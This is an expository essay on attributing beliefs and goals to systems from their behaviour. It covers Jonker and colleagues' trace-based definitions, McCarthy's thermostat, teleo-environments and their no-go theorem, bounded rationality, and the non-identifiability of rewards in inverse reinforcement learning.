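Jonker and colleagues want people and programs to use such statements to anticipate each other. In their main example, a manager notices that a cooperative employee sometimes tries to get out of a task. The employee desires to avoid the task when he hears the request, sees that it is urgent, and has had no earlier warning that it might come up. The desire becomes an intention if he also believes that colleagues could do the task and have room in their diaries. He acts on the intention if he believes his own diary is full.

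The manager can step in at three points. She can warn him in advance that an urgent task may turn up, so that the desire doesn't arise. She can tell him that only he has the expertise, which removes the reason for the intention. Or she can pass one of his other tasks to a colleague, so that his diary is no longer full.

This is sensible management, but it goes beyond the definitions. Jonker and colleagues claim only that certain things regularly come before others, and they don't call these relations causal. A manager who gives advance warning assumes that the pattern will hold when she changes the circumstances. But the employee may really object to her habit of planning badly, of which the lack of warning has so far been a sign. He would then refuse the next task even with a warning. Justifying the advice requires a claim about the employee's policy, but the manager has seen only traces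 of his behaviour.

### Other statements that pass the test

Finding a suitable past statement may require searching many histories, a task that Jonker and colleagues compare to machine learning. Once the observer has one, they can quickly check it against a new situation. But an observer can also produce such a statement without any insight.

The moment just before the animal first eats is time 3 in trace 1 and time 4 in traces 2 and 4. Suppose the intention statement is "the inputs so far are exactly one of the three input histories leading up to these moments". This is a past statement about inputs. Whenever it is true, the animal believes the screen is gone and goes on to eat, and every meal comes after one of these moments. The statement therefore passes, even on the strict reading of "later", under which the published statement fails.

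The definitions don't require a statement to be short, or to apply to anything outside the record. The list never predicts that the animal will eat in a new situation, and if it does eat, the observer can add a fourth history. If histories can be any length, no finite list can cover a whole policy, so the observer has some need to find a pattern when the set of traces is larger, but very little when there are only four.

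Other rivals generalise. "The animal saw food at time 0 or time 1" is true in traces 1, 2 and 4 and false in trace 3, and it passes whenever the published statement does. On this account, the animal needs to see food early, and it doesn't matter whether the food then disappears. We could tell the two statements apart by leaving food in view from the start and lifting the screen at time 3. The published statement implies that the animal won't eat, and the rival implies that it will. Until somebody runs that trial, the definitions give no reason to prefer either statement.

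The definitions even leave open what counts as the opportunity. Suppose the opportunity is the *presence* of the screen, and the intention statement is "the animal has at some point seen food and then seen it gone". Both hold at time 2 in traces 1, 2 and 4, and the animal eats two or three steps later. It never eats without both having held first. The animal would then count as taking its opportunity when the screen appears, which is surely wrong. The definitions allow this because they set no limit on the delay between an intention and its action. Later work adds such limits through the leads-to relation. For example, *BDI-modelling of complex intracellular dynamics* (Jonker, Snoep and colleagues, 2008) uses it to simulate the bacterium *E. coli*.

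The conditions for desire are even looser. They don't require a desire to differ from the intention it is supposed to explain. If an intention may arise at the same moment as its desire, the published intention statement meets the conditions for being its own desire statement, with the presence of food as the reason.

The test does exclude some attributions. "The animal always intends to eat" fails because in trace 3 the animal believes the screen is gone and does not eat. If a fifth trace had the same inputs as trace 1 but no meal, no past statement about inputs could pass, because any such statement that was true before the meal in trace 1 would also be true in the fifth trace, where no meal follows. If Dennett's lectern has no inputs, it has no beliefs, so it cannot believe it has an opportunity to stay where it is and therefore cannot intend to stay there.

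### What the observer has to assume

Jonker and colleagues assume determinism because two copies of an agent could otherwise receive identical inputs and behave differently. Under this assumption, copies with the same history of inputs end up in the same internal state, which is reasonable for a program on a deterministic machine. Most of the definitions make sense without the assumption, but the search for a past statement would then probably fail. Even if two animals are deterministic and have identical inputs from time 0 onwards, they may behave differently because one of them ate an hour before the record began. The observer then has to extend the record backwards or count the state of the stomach as an input.

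Jonker and colleagues assume that the observer has already made this decision about the interface. They call the assumption severe, because it may be hard to tell whether a movement is an action, and they do not address the problem.

They are less strict about the assumption that every action is intended, and suggest that anyone who wants to allow for unintended actions can drop the necessity condition. But that condition also rules out statements that are never true, which satisfy the sufficiency condition trivially. Without it, an observer could watch the animal eat all day and maintain that it never intended to.

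The definition of belief as uncontradicted input is also very thin. Jonker and colleagues say it could be refined, for example to allow for unreliable senses or informants. As it stands, the system believes whatever it last heard and infers nothing. This is a problem for their own example, in which the employee has to believe that his colleagues are capable *and* have time. The listed inputs supply these as two separate observations, so under the definition he would believe each but not the conjunction.

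The largest omission is rationality, on which Dennett's predictions depend. Jonker and colleagues mention that an action may help to fulfil a desire, but none of their conditions requires it. They note that, unlike research on plan recognition, their method does not rely on knowledge of what actions bring about. The intention statement would meet their conditions even if eating poisoned the animal. The method finds a regularity that runs from inputs through two intermediate statements to an action, and the observer supplies the label "desire" for one of those statements.

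An internal state, if the system has any, represents an intention if the statement "the system is in this state at *t*" meets the same conditions. (Treur later used the term "temporal factorisation" for the general step of placing a present state between a past pattern and a future one.) The conditions concern timing and not causes, so a light inside a robot would qualify if it came on at the right moments, even if it had no effect on anything. Meeting them therefore would not show that a system has an internal goal structure, which has to help cause the behaviour.

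### McCarthy's thermostat

An earlier proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy does include a rationality condition. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) begins with a function *B* that assigns beliefs to the states of a machine, where *B*(*s*, *p*) means that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. The sentences belong to the observer's language, and the machine need not store them. McCarthy doubted that anyone could write down a single *B* for all machines. He instead proposed what he called a second-order definition, a set of criteria for judging whether a given *B* is a good one for a given machine in a given world.

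McCarthy wants the ascribed beliefs to include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, to be as consistent as possible, and to change reasonably, through inference, observation or messages. If some beliefs express goals, the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve those goals. He also prefers to ascribe fewer beliefs that change less often, provided they still account for the machine's behaviour and changes of state.

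McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat. It can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is that the room should be OK. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heat on at 19 or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and leaves it as it is in between. If the temperature goes 18, 20, 22, 20, the heat is on, on, off and off. The current reading doesn't determine the output, since the heat is on at the first 20 and off at the second. The history does, because the heat is on if the last reading outside the middle range was cold. McCarthy's ascription is coarser, since the thermostat believes the room is OK at both readings of 20, but it explains why sending the message "too cold" to the furnace makes sense.

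He admits that the beliefs add little to our understanding of a single thermostat. They are more useful for thermostats in general, because the same three beliefs fit devices that measure temperature in different ways. He also wants to say that a thermostat with its wires cut still knows the room is too cold, because describing it this way may help someone repair it. Jonker and colleagues' definition gives a similar result, because it makes belief depend only on input.

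Like McCarthy's proposal, the 2002 conditions are criteria for judging a candidate, which is what he meant by a second-order definition. His criteria are vaguer, but they include economy and rationality, which the later conditions lack. A list of three histories would do badly on economy, and he prefers ascriptions that fit a whole family of machines to ones that fit a single machine. An intention to eat that the animal forms because there is nothing to eat would do badly on rationality. However, nobody can apply his criteria mechanically, and McCarthy thought they should stay rather vague.

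He expected little indeterminacy in good ascriptions of belief, observing that a cryptogram almost never has two different solutions unless the text is very short. If several reasonably good ascriptions remained, the machine would count as believing only what they all agreed on. Four traces of six steps are comparable to a very short text, so they may allow several good ascriptions.

McCarthy's *B*, however, starts from the machine's state rather than its behaviour. In a note to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he objects to behavioural definitions because one mental quality may stop another from showing. For example, I may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. He argues that a strict behaviourist trying to understand a computer would get nowhere by defining each of its qualities separately in terms of behaviour. Progress would come from positing a memory, an arithmetic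 unit and a control structure all at once and comparing the predictions with experiment. This is a good argument for positing internal structure when investigating a system, but it doesn't show that the structure has to be part of what "belief" means.

### Knowledge without stored sentences

The situated-automata approach also starts from the machine's state. A machine in a given state knows *p* if *p* is true in every situation the environment could be in while the machine is in that state. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted this definition with the view that a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, used the definition to analyse circuits, starting from individual gates. Knowledge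 in this sense obeys S5, a standard logic of knowledge in which whatever one knows is true and one knows everything that follows from what one knows.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition of knowledge can give different results from Jonker and colleagues' definition of belief as uncontradicted input. Suppose food appears only when a keeper has put it out, and seeing food puts the animal into a state it is never in otherwise. By Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition, the animal in that state knows that a keeper has been there, even if it has never seen one. By Jonker and colleagues' definition, it doesn't believe this, because it never received that input. Now suppose the keeper puts the screen back while the animal is asleep. Jonker and colleagues would say that it still believes the screen is gone. Rosenschein and Kaelbling would say only that it doesn't *know* this, since their definition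 doesn't cover false beliefs. To apply their definition, an observer also needs to know which situations are possible, which can't be determined from traces alone. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, found that the properties of this kind of knowledge depend, sometimes subtly, on the assumptions made about the system.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling's later work includes a definition of goals, so Jonker and colleagues are not quite fair to it when they object that the pair give no account of desire or intention. In *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990), a machine with an overall goal *N* has a further goal *P* if its state carries the information that *P* implies *N*. A chess program that wants to win has the goal of taking the queen if, in every situation compatible with its state, taking the queen means winning. If "implies"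 has its ordinary logical meaning, anything the program knows to be false also becomes one of its goals, because a falsehood implies everything. The more serious limitation is that the definition yields further goals only once we have *N*. A designer can supply *N*, but an observer who has only the inputs and outputs still has to work it out.

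## Attributing a goal and beliefs to a whole policy

Rosenschein and Kaelbling could work out a machine's further goals only after someone had supplied its overall goal. McGregor and colleagues start from a system's policy, with no goal or beliefs given, and ask which combinations of goal and belief would make that policy the best available. This assumes the observer knows, or at least has a model of, how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, which is far more than Jonker and colleagues' observer has.

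The idea continues earlier research on "as-if" agency. In *The Bayesian Stance* (2017), Simon McGregor called a system an as-if agent, relative to a theory of rationality and some cognitive parameters, if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions the theory recommends given those parameters. This definition leaves open whether the system is truly an agent. A well-known AI textbook counts thermostats as agents and the philosopher Fred Dretske denied that they are, but people on both sides can accept that a thermostat acts in some ways as if it were one. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) added that the attributed beliefs should change over time as Bayes' theorem prescribes, but it attributed them to internal states, through an interpretation map. The newer work also considers change over time, but goes back to using behaviour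 alone.

### The blob and the ball

*The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) explains why anyone would want to describe a system by means of an imagined environment. In its example, a scientist with no concept of belief or goal studies a small blob. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged surface and drops out of one of two chutes within five seconds. In over 90% of trials, the blob is under the correct chute by then, and it never exceeds a certain speed. Without knowing how the blob works, the scientist can predict roughly where it will be after three seconds, because it has to be near enough to the ball's chute to get there in the remaining two. Predicting what the blob will do from where it will end up is a little like attributing a goal to it.

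Now suppose the surface is inside a lead-lined box. After the box closes, the scientist switches on a magnetic field that diverts the ball to the other chute. The field can't affect the blob, so the blob should move as if the field were off, towards the wrong chute. To predict this, she has to imagine a world without the field and ask which movements would put the blob under the ball there. McGregor and Chrisley treat the imagined world as the blob's belief and being under the ball as its goal.

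The scientist relies on more than the blob's behaviour here. She knows how lead affects magnetic fields, and she picks the imagined world because it is typical, with balls rolling undisturbed. McGregor, timorl and Virgo's framework uses neither fact and allows any imagined environment, typical or not, in which the system's policy would do as well as possible.

### Transducers

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, represent a policy as a transducer, which is a pair π = (*p*, *t*). The distribution *p* gives the probability of each possible next output. The function *t* takes an input *x* and an output *y* with nonzero probability, and returns another transducer *t*(*x*, *y*) that describes how the system will behave from then on.

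Suppose a chess program playing White opens with the king's pawn 60% of the time and the queen's pawn 40% of the time. These probabilities are *p*. If the program moves its king's pawn and Black does the same, *t* gives the rule for the rest of that game. This rule is itself a transducer, with its own probabilities for White's second move. If Black replies differently, *t* may give another rule.

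The definition looks circular because it defines transducers in terms of transducers and has no starting point. A method called coinduction makes it rigorous. Ordinary induction builds finite objects from a base case, while coinduction describes an infinite object by what we can observe of it now and what remains afterwards. McGregor and colleagues prove that a transducer contains the same information as a rule that gives probabilities for outputs after every finite history, with no output depending on later inputs, and contains nothing about internal states. Ruth and Sally, Dennett's two robots with different insides, are therefore the same transducer if the interface leaves out their timing.

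Transducers also bring in Bayes' theorem. Suppose a tournament organiser tosses a coin to choose between two programs, one that opens with the queen's pawn 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. To a player who doesn't know which program he is facing, the pair behaves like a single transducer that opens with the queen's pawn half the time. If it does, the next transducer is a mixture in which the first program has a weight of

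(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

This is the probability that Bayes' theorem gives for facing the first program. So we can represent uncertainty about an environment as a mixture of environments, and the uncertainty will update correctly as the mixture receives inputs and gives outputs.

### An environment with a success signal

A teleo-environment ε is a transducer that takes the system's outputs as its inputs. It outputs the system's inputs, plus a signal that is either ⊤ (success) or ⊥ (no success). The system and the environment produce their outputs at the same moment, so an action can affect success only from the next step onwards. The system never receives the success signal, so it generally cannot detect whether it has already succeeded.

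The success probability of a policy π in ε is the probability that ⊤ occurs at least once:

S(π, ε) = Σ P(the first success comes at step *n*),

where the sum runs over all steps *n*. The policy is optimal for ε if S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every other policy π′. If so, ε is a permissible attribution. The observer may say that the system behaves as though it believed it was in ε and wanted to bring about ⊤.

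Suppose a robot always turns left at a junction, and its run then ends. In one teleo-environment, a parcel lies on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3, and success means reaching the parcel. Turning left is more likely to succeed, so the robot's policy is optimal. It is also optimal if the parcel is on the left with probability 0.51, or if there is no parcel and success means falling into a pit that is probably on the left. All three are permissible attributions.

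The observer can't vary the goal while holding the environment fixed, because the success signal is one of the environment's outputs. Belief and goal are therefore attributed together as a single object, which fits Chisholm's and Geach's point that neither has consequences for behaviour without the other. This approach also avoids Hausman's objection to inferring preferences from choices, since McGregor and colleagues don't try to infer preferences.

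Nothing requires ε to resemble the robot's actual surroundings, so there may be no parcel in the building. Researchers working on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience that also assigns beliefs to physical systems, tend to look for one privileged belief state that relates to the system's actual or typical environment. McGregor, timorl and Virgo leave the real environment out entirely. False beliefs therefore don't need the special explanation they needed in Dennett's account, but the observer also loses Bennett's check that beliefs must depend on what the system's senses could have picked up. A much weaker requirement about how beliefs change replaces that check.

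### Value-laden filtering

Suppose π is optimal for ε, and the system then gives output *y* and receives input *x*. The observer may now attribute to the system the environment we get by updating ε on *x*, *y* and ⊥ with Bayes' theorem. McGregor and colleagues show that updating on *x* and *y* alone can give the wrong environment. Including ⊥ treats the system as if it had learned that it has not yet succeeded, even though it receives no such signal and may in fact have succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering. "Filtering" is the usual term for updating beliefs step by step about something that changes.

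Their example has two environments, X and Y, which the system cannot tell apart. The system could be the crew of a ship that can transmit but not receive. The ship sends a distress call, and with probability 0.9 the coastguard hears it and then listens on channel A. Otherwise the coastguard listens on channel B. The crew can call once more, and a call on the right channel is certain to get through.

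If the crew calls on A, the coastguard will hear at least one call with probability 0.9, because the second call gets through only if the first one did. If it calls on B, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The crew should therefore use channel B, although the coastguard is nine times as likely to be listening on A.

An ordinary Bayesian update leaves the attributed belief at 0.9 for channel A. Given that belief, and with success still possible on either channel, the best policy from now on is to call on A. A crew that had been acting optimally all along would then look irrational for calling on B. If we also update on ⊥, we rule out the case where the coastguard heard the first call. The attributed belief is then that the coastguard is certainly on B, so calling on B is optimal again.

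The theorem behind this has a short proof. Suppose that after some history without success, π's remaining behaviour were not the best available for the updated environment. A policy that copied π everywhere except after this history, where it switched to a better continuation, would have a higher total success probability, so π would not have been optimal. The argument does not apply to histories in which the system has already succeeded, because nothing it does afterwards can change the total.

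"Belief" is a strange word for the result, because the crew may be fairly confident that the first call got through, and might even bet on it at nine to one. The update describes the supposition they should act on, because their choice makes no difference if that supposition is false.

McGregor and colleagues propose an alternative called single-success truncation. The observer replaces ε with an environment Z(ε) that behaves the same way, except that it never signals success a second time. Every policy has the same success probability in Z(ε) as in ε, so the same policies are optimal in both, but ordinary Bayesian updating works in Z(ε). The crew still believes with probability 0.9 that the coastguard is on A. If it is, it has already heard the first call, so a second call has no chance of success on A and a 0.1 chance on B.

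We can thus describe the same crew either as supposing that its first call failed, or as thinking that the call probably succeeded and caring only about the first success. The two descriptions differ in both the belief and the goal, much as the probabilities in Savage's theory could change if the utilities changed to match.

The updated environment is one of many permissible attributions for what remains of the policy. An observer could replace the old attribution at every step with an unrelated one that also passes the test. To prevent this, we have to add a requirement that attributions at successive moments fit together. The theorem does not impose this requirement, but it shows that any optimal policy can meet it.

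### Every deterministic policy passes

A permissible attribution is easy to find for any system. In an environment where success is impossible, every policy has a success probability of 0, so every policy is optimal. Such an attribution is useless for prediction because it permits any behaviour. A stricter test requires a teleo-environment in which the system's policy is the *only* optimal one. An observer who knew that environment could work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy passes this test if and only if it is deterministic.

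A policy that randomises can never be the only optimal one. In any teleo-environment, the program that opens with the king's pawn 60% of the time has a success probability that is a weighted average of the success probabilities of two other programs. One always opens with the king's pawn and the other always opens with the queen's pawn, and both then continue as the original would. At least one of them does at least as well as the average, so the original can at most tie for best. The same argument applies to randomising at any point in the game.

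The other half of the proof requires a suitable environment for each deterministic policy π. McGregor, timorl and Virgo use one that sends random inputs and, as long as the system follows π, signals success with probability ¾ at each step. If the system departs from π even once, the environment never signals success again.

A system that follows π eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system that departs from π at the first step still has a ¾ chance of succeeding at that step, but no chance afterwards. If it first departs at the third step, it has three chances, so it fails with probability (¼)³ and succeeds with probability 63/64. Every other policy also succeeds with probability below 1. The inputs are random so that every possible history has some chance of occurring before the first success. Even a system that departs from π only after one particular sequence of a hundred inputs is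 therefore slightly less likely to succeed. The chance of success at each step must be below 1, because otherwise the system would be certain to succeed at the first step and could then depart from π without reducing its overall chance of success.

Using this environment amounts to attributing to the system the belief that its goal will become impossible to reach unless it acts exactly as it does. Dennett refused to attribute to a lectern the desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world, because the attribution had been chosen to fit. The construction here produces such attributions for any deterministic system. The lectern is an even more extreme case, because if its only possible output is to stay where it is, it has only one possible policy, and that policy is uniquely optimal in every teleo-environment.

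McGregor and colleagues call this, in a sense, a no-go theorem. An observer can't tell whether a system is an agent by checking that its policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, because every policy is. Checking that the policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment only shows whether it is free of randomness, so a good poker player who bluffs at random would fail this stricter test even though a stopped clock would pass it.

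The observer usually can't tell whether a system is deterministic. The history grows with each step, so no history occurs twice within a single trace, and some deterministic policy therefore fits any trace. To detect randomness, the observer would have to restart the system, be sure it was in the same condition as before, give it the same inputs and see it respond differently.

Behaviour could still be evidence of agency, because the theorem counts every teleo-environment, however contrived, and a test might allow only some of them or treat some as more plausible than others. Orseau and colleagues did something like this in *Agents and Devices* (2018) by fixing in advance what counts as an agent and what doesn't. But the theorem does mean that any such test can pick out agents only because of its restriction or weighting, which the observer has to defend on other grounds.

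In Savage's theorem, too, an agent can fit the pattern without having the attitudes, but the probabilities and utilities are unique apart from a change of scale. The teleo-environments that single out a given policy can be completely different from one another. A sensible chess program might be uniquely optimal both for an environment in which opponents play reasonable chess and success is checkmate and for the one that compares each of its moves with the move the policy specifies.

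### Limited memory and the absent-minded driver

Real systems have limited memory and time, so their policies are seldom the best possible. McGregor and colleagues allow for this by comparing a policy only with others in some class *T*, such as the policies that a machine with a given amount of memory could carry out. A policy in *T* is *T*-optimal for ε if no other policy in *T* has a higher success probability in ε. An observer can then call a system rational given its limits.

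Whether the attributed beliefs still update properly depends on *T*. The proof of value-laden filtering built a better policy by following one policy up to a certain history and then switching to another, which McGregor, timorl and Virgo call splicing. The proof still works if splicing two members of *T* always produces another member of *T*, as it does for the class of deterministic policies. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. They claim, without a formal proof, that beliefs also update properly for the class of policies that may randomise at most once, even though splicing two of these can produce a policy that randomises twice.

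The class of policies that need no memory does not have the property. The absent-minded driver problem, introduced by Piccione and Rubinstein in 1997, shows why. In McGregor, timorl and Virgo's simplified version, a driver is on a motorway with infinitely many identical exits and wants to turn off at the second one. He remembers nothing, so at each exit he doesn't know whether he has passed any others. He can only turn off with some fixed probability *q*. He succeeds if he continues once and then turns off, which has probability (1 − *q*) × *q*.

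If he always turns off, he takes the first exit and fails, and if he never does, he drives on for ever. With *q* = 0.3 his chance of success is 0.21, and with *q* = 0.5 it reaches its maximum of 0.25. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal memoryless policy. A random policy can thus be uniquely optimal within a restricted class, which is impossible when the system has no limits.

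Now suppose the driver has passed the first exit. Value-laden filtering updates the attributed belief, making it certain that the next exit is the right one. Given that belief, a memoryless driver who turns off with probability 0.9 would succeed 90% of the time, but our driver still tosses his coin and succeeds only half the time. His policy was optimal within its class at the start but is no longer optimal after the first exit. He needs a policy of continuing at the first exit and probably turning off at the second, which he could follow only if he remembered passing the first.

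The driver's problem therefore fits him only at the start, unless the observer gives up on consistent updating. An environment where he never succeeds still fits him at every exit, but attributing it to him is uninformative. This seems right, because the driver forgets, and a description in which his beliefs always reflect what has happened to him ought to fail.

Randomness is not the cause of this problem. McGregor and colleagues construct another case for machines with several memory states. In the two-state version, the machine must first output 3 and then copy each input, which is always 1 or 2. Copying perfectly requires both states, one for each input. But the machine has to start in one of them, and that state must also be able to output 3, so it will copy one of the inputs badly. After the first output, a machine that almost never output 3 would do better, but it would almost never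 have got past the start.

Restricting the class also brings back the problem of how much error to permit. If *T* contains only the system's own policy, that policy is *T*-optimal for every teleo-environment, and the observer may attribute anything, but hardly any real creature is rational if *T* contains all policies. The framework makes the choice of *T* explicit, but someone still has to justify it with facts about the system's memory or computing power, because we can rarely infer from inputs and outputs what else the system could have done with the same resources.

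### Reasoners who miss the consequences

In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Mark Jago argues that the intentional stance attributes too many beliefs to reasoners with limited abilities. He criticises Dennett for first assuming perfect rationality and then revising it downwards. Suppose a first-year logic student believes that he should answer the exam questions and give the answers he thinks are true. If he also believed everything that follows from his other beliefs, we should expect him to do very well. Likewise, a mathematics student who knows the axioms of a theory would already believe all of its theorems. Jago holds that we should not attribute a belief to someone whose cognitive limits would prevent them from assenting to it.

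He then asks how one is supposed to revise downwards. The logician Jaakko Hintikka measured logical competence by how deeply a sentence's quantifiers ("everyone", "someone") are nested, so that a person of competence *d* recognises valid sentences up to depth *d*. On this measure, everyone still believes every logical truth without quantifiers, however long. It also gives each person the same competence in every subject. Jago points out that a mathematician may prove a difficult theorem after months of work and then have trouble with what looks like a simpler corollary.

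Jago instead builds up a person's beliefs from a starting set. The observer begins with the sentences that the person's actions and statements show they accept, and adds what they have directly experienced. The observer then adds conclusions the person could reach in at most δ single steps of inference, choosing the smallest δ that explains the behaviour. To explain why a woman took her umbrella, we need her to believe that black clouds mean rain, that there are black clouds overhead and that umbrellas keep people dry, and to draw a conclusion or two. We don't need to assume that she could solve the Riemann hypothesis. Jago also leaves out inferences that are irrelevant to the behaviour, to avoid assuming that the person reasons equally well about everything.

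The objection raises a difficulty for McGregor, timorl and Virgo. Suppose the logic student writes a wrong answer to question five. His policy is then not optimal for an environment in which success means getting every answer right and the examiner marks correctly. The observer can attribute to him an environment in which the examiner accepts the wrong answer, but this describes a student with a false belief about the examiner, when he is actually confused about logic. Alternatively, the observer can compare the student only with policies that he could carry out. This is closer to the truth but requires knowing the limits of his reasoning.

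Jago's method describes the muddle better, but it needs more than a purely behavioural definition allows. The observer has to treat some outputs as sentences the person accepts, and so must already understand them. The observer also needs a list of the inference rules the person uses. For artificial systems, Jago recommends using the rules the system actually runs on, which requires examining its internals.

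McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework determines which attributions are consistent with a policy, but not which of those are better, more natural or more useful. As a result, it cannot express Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is worth taking towards some systems and not others. They suspect that the solution involves bounded rationality, which they have only begun to work on.

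Teleo-environments also do not capture how a belief is framed. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits in it is 49, but the two claims are true in exactly the same environments. A person asked about the square may hesitate or get it wrong. If the interface records timing, the hesitation is part of the policy, but a teleo-environment cannot represent the two ways of thinking about the seven biscuits that would explain it.

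## Why the same behaviour fits many attributions

Even if we hold the attributed beliefs fixed, many different goals fit the same policy. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning fix the beliefs by assuming that the agent knows its environment, then try to infer its reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each state. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), partly in the hope of finding out what a natural system is maximising.

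The environment consists of states *s*, actions *a* and the probability T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that an action leads from one state to another. If *f*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for an action, an optimal agent maximises the expected value of

*f*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*f*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*f*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …,

where the discount factor γ is less than 1, so that later rewards count for less.

An agent that wants nothing has a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour we observe. A teleo-environment with no chance of success does the same. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing a reward under which the observed policy clearly beats its alternatives. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the condition as a requirement that the expert's total reward exceed that of any alternative policy by a margin. This excludes the zero reward,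 but nothing in the behaviour supports the condition, since an animal may be nearly indifferent between what it does and what it might have done.

### Reshaping a reward

Suppose a chess program can develop a knight, which leads to a win on its next move, or bring out its queen, which leads to a draw. A win is worth 8, a draw is worth 4, and the discount factor γ is ½. Developing the knight is worth ½ × 8 = 4 and bringing out the queen is worth ½ × 4 = 2, so the program develops its knight.

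Now suppose the program also gets a reward of 3 for bringing out its queen, but loses 6 on its next move. Because the loss comes one move later, it counts half as much, so the two changes cancel.

| Reward function | Opening | First move | Second move | Total if γ = ½ | Total if γ = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Knight | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Original | Queen | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Reshaped | Knight | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
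| Reshaped | Queen | 3 | −2 | 2 | 2.5 |

When γ is ½, the program develops its knight under either reward. An observer could therefore say that a program that never brings its queen out early enjoys bringing it out, but refrains because it dislikes what comes next.

In 1999, Ng and two colleagues gave the general rule, which assigns any number Υ(*s*) to each state and adds γΥ(*s*′) − Υ(*s*) to the reward for every move from *s* to *s*′. In the example, Υ is 6 when the queen is out and 0 otherwise. This moves reward between times, whereas exchanging beliefs for utilities in Savage's theory moved it between states of the world.

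It would help to know how much the program prefers opening with its knight. A program that always plays the best move doesn't reveal this, but one that sometimes plays worse moves may. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's total value, including its later effects, and λ sets how random the choice is. If we know that λ is 1 and the program plays the knight about 88% of the time, we can work out that the two openings differ in value by 2. We still can't tell how much of that difference comes from the move itself and how much from what follows it.

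Cao and colleagues prove that this is exactly what remains unknown. For any policy π of this kind and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, the reward

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

makes π optimal, and no other rewards do. (The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′.) The function *v* turns out to be the value of being in each state, and we can choose it freely. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 30 actions in each, a reward function consists of 3000 numbers. The policy supplies 29 independent probabilities per state, or 2900 in all, which leaves 100 numbers to choose.

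If we choose *v* = 0, the reward for each action is λ times the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. The chess program then gets −0.13 for moving its knight, −2.13 for moving its queen and nothing for winning. This reward describes a program that doesn't care how the game ends and prefers to do what it usually does.

### Changing the environment

Under both rewards in the table, the knight is the better opening when γ is ½. When γ is ¼, the knight is still better under the original reward, by 2 to 1, but the queen is better under the reshaped one, by 2.5 to 2. If we could watch a less patient program with the same reward and a γ of ¼, we could tell from its opening which of the two rewards to attribute.

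Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for an experimenter who can choose the environment, like a psychologist who rebuilds a mouse's maze. They separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first, which they call representational and regard as superficial, arises because some rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) are the same incentives in different units. The second arises because other rewards lead to the same behaviour only in the environments tried so far, and further experiments can separate these. A small number of experiments is enough to do so if the experimenter may impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions. No experiment can rule out the zero reward, so Amin and Singh don't require their method to recognise an agent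 with no preferences.

Cao and colleagues can recover the reward from behaviour in only two environments, or under two discount factors, provided the two differ enough. With 100 states and 30 actions, the two policies give 3000 equations for 200 unknown state values, which usually determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when one can reshape the reward in each environment so that the two results coincide.

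The observer also has to decide what the reward may depend on. Amin and Singh let it depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues on the state and the action. If it may also depend on the next state, Ng's reshaping preserves the best policy whatever the transition probabilities are, so the observer can't distinguish the reshaped reward from the original by rebuilding the maze while γ stays the same.

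The new evidence in these experiments is behaviour. In this literature, a policy covers the states of one environment. A rule for responding to every sequence of inputs would cover both mazes, as long as the mouse can tell them apart. But the observer also assumes that the mouse wants the same things in both mazes and that it acts optimally, or with a known amount of noise, in each.

### What remains unidentified

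For some purposes, we don't need to know which of the remaining rewards is right. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out the ambiguity left by several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between whole sequences of actions. They then examine how it affects uses of the reward. If every reward that fits the data gives the same best policy in the environment we care about, the ambiguity doesn't matter there. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly finds that obtaining good policies for unknown environments requires less than identifying the reward.

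Recent work extends these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in very general state and action spaces, we can change a reward without changing the optimal behaviour only by reshaping it, altering it for situations that have no chance of occurring, or both. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this ambiguity as "a fact about the model" and not about any method of estimation, so more data of the same kind won't help. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only for a reward that preserves how players respond to each other, but shows that watching one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to find even that.

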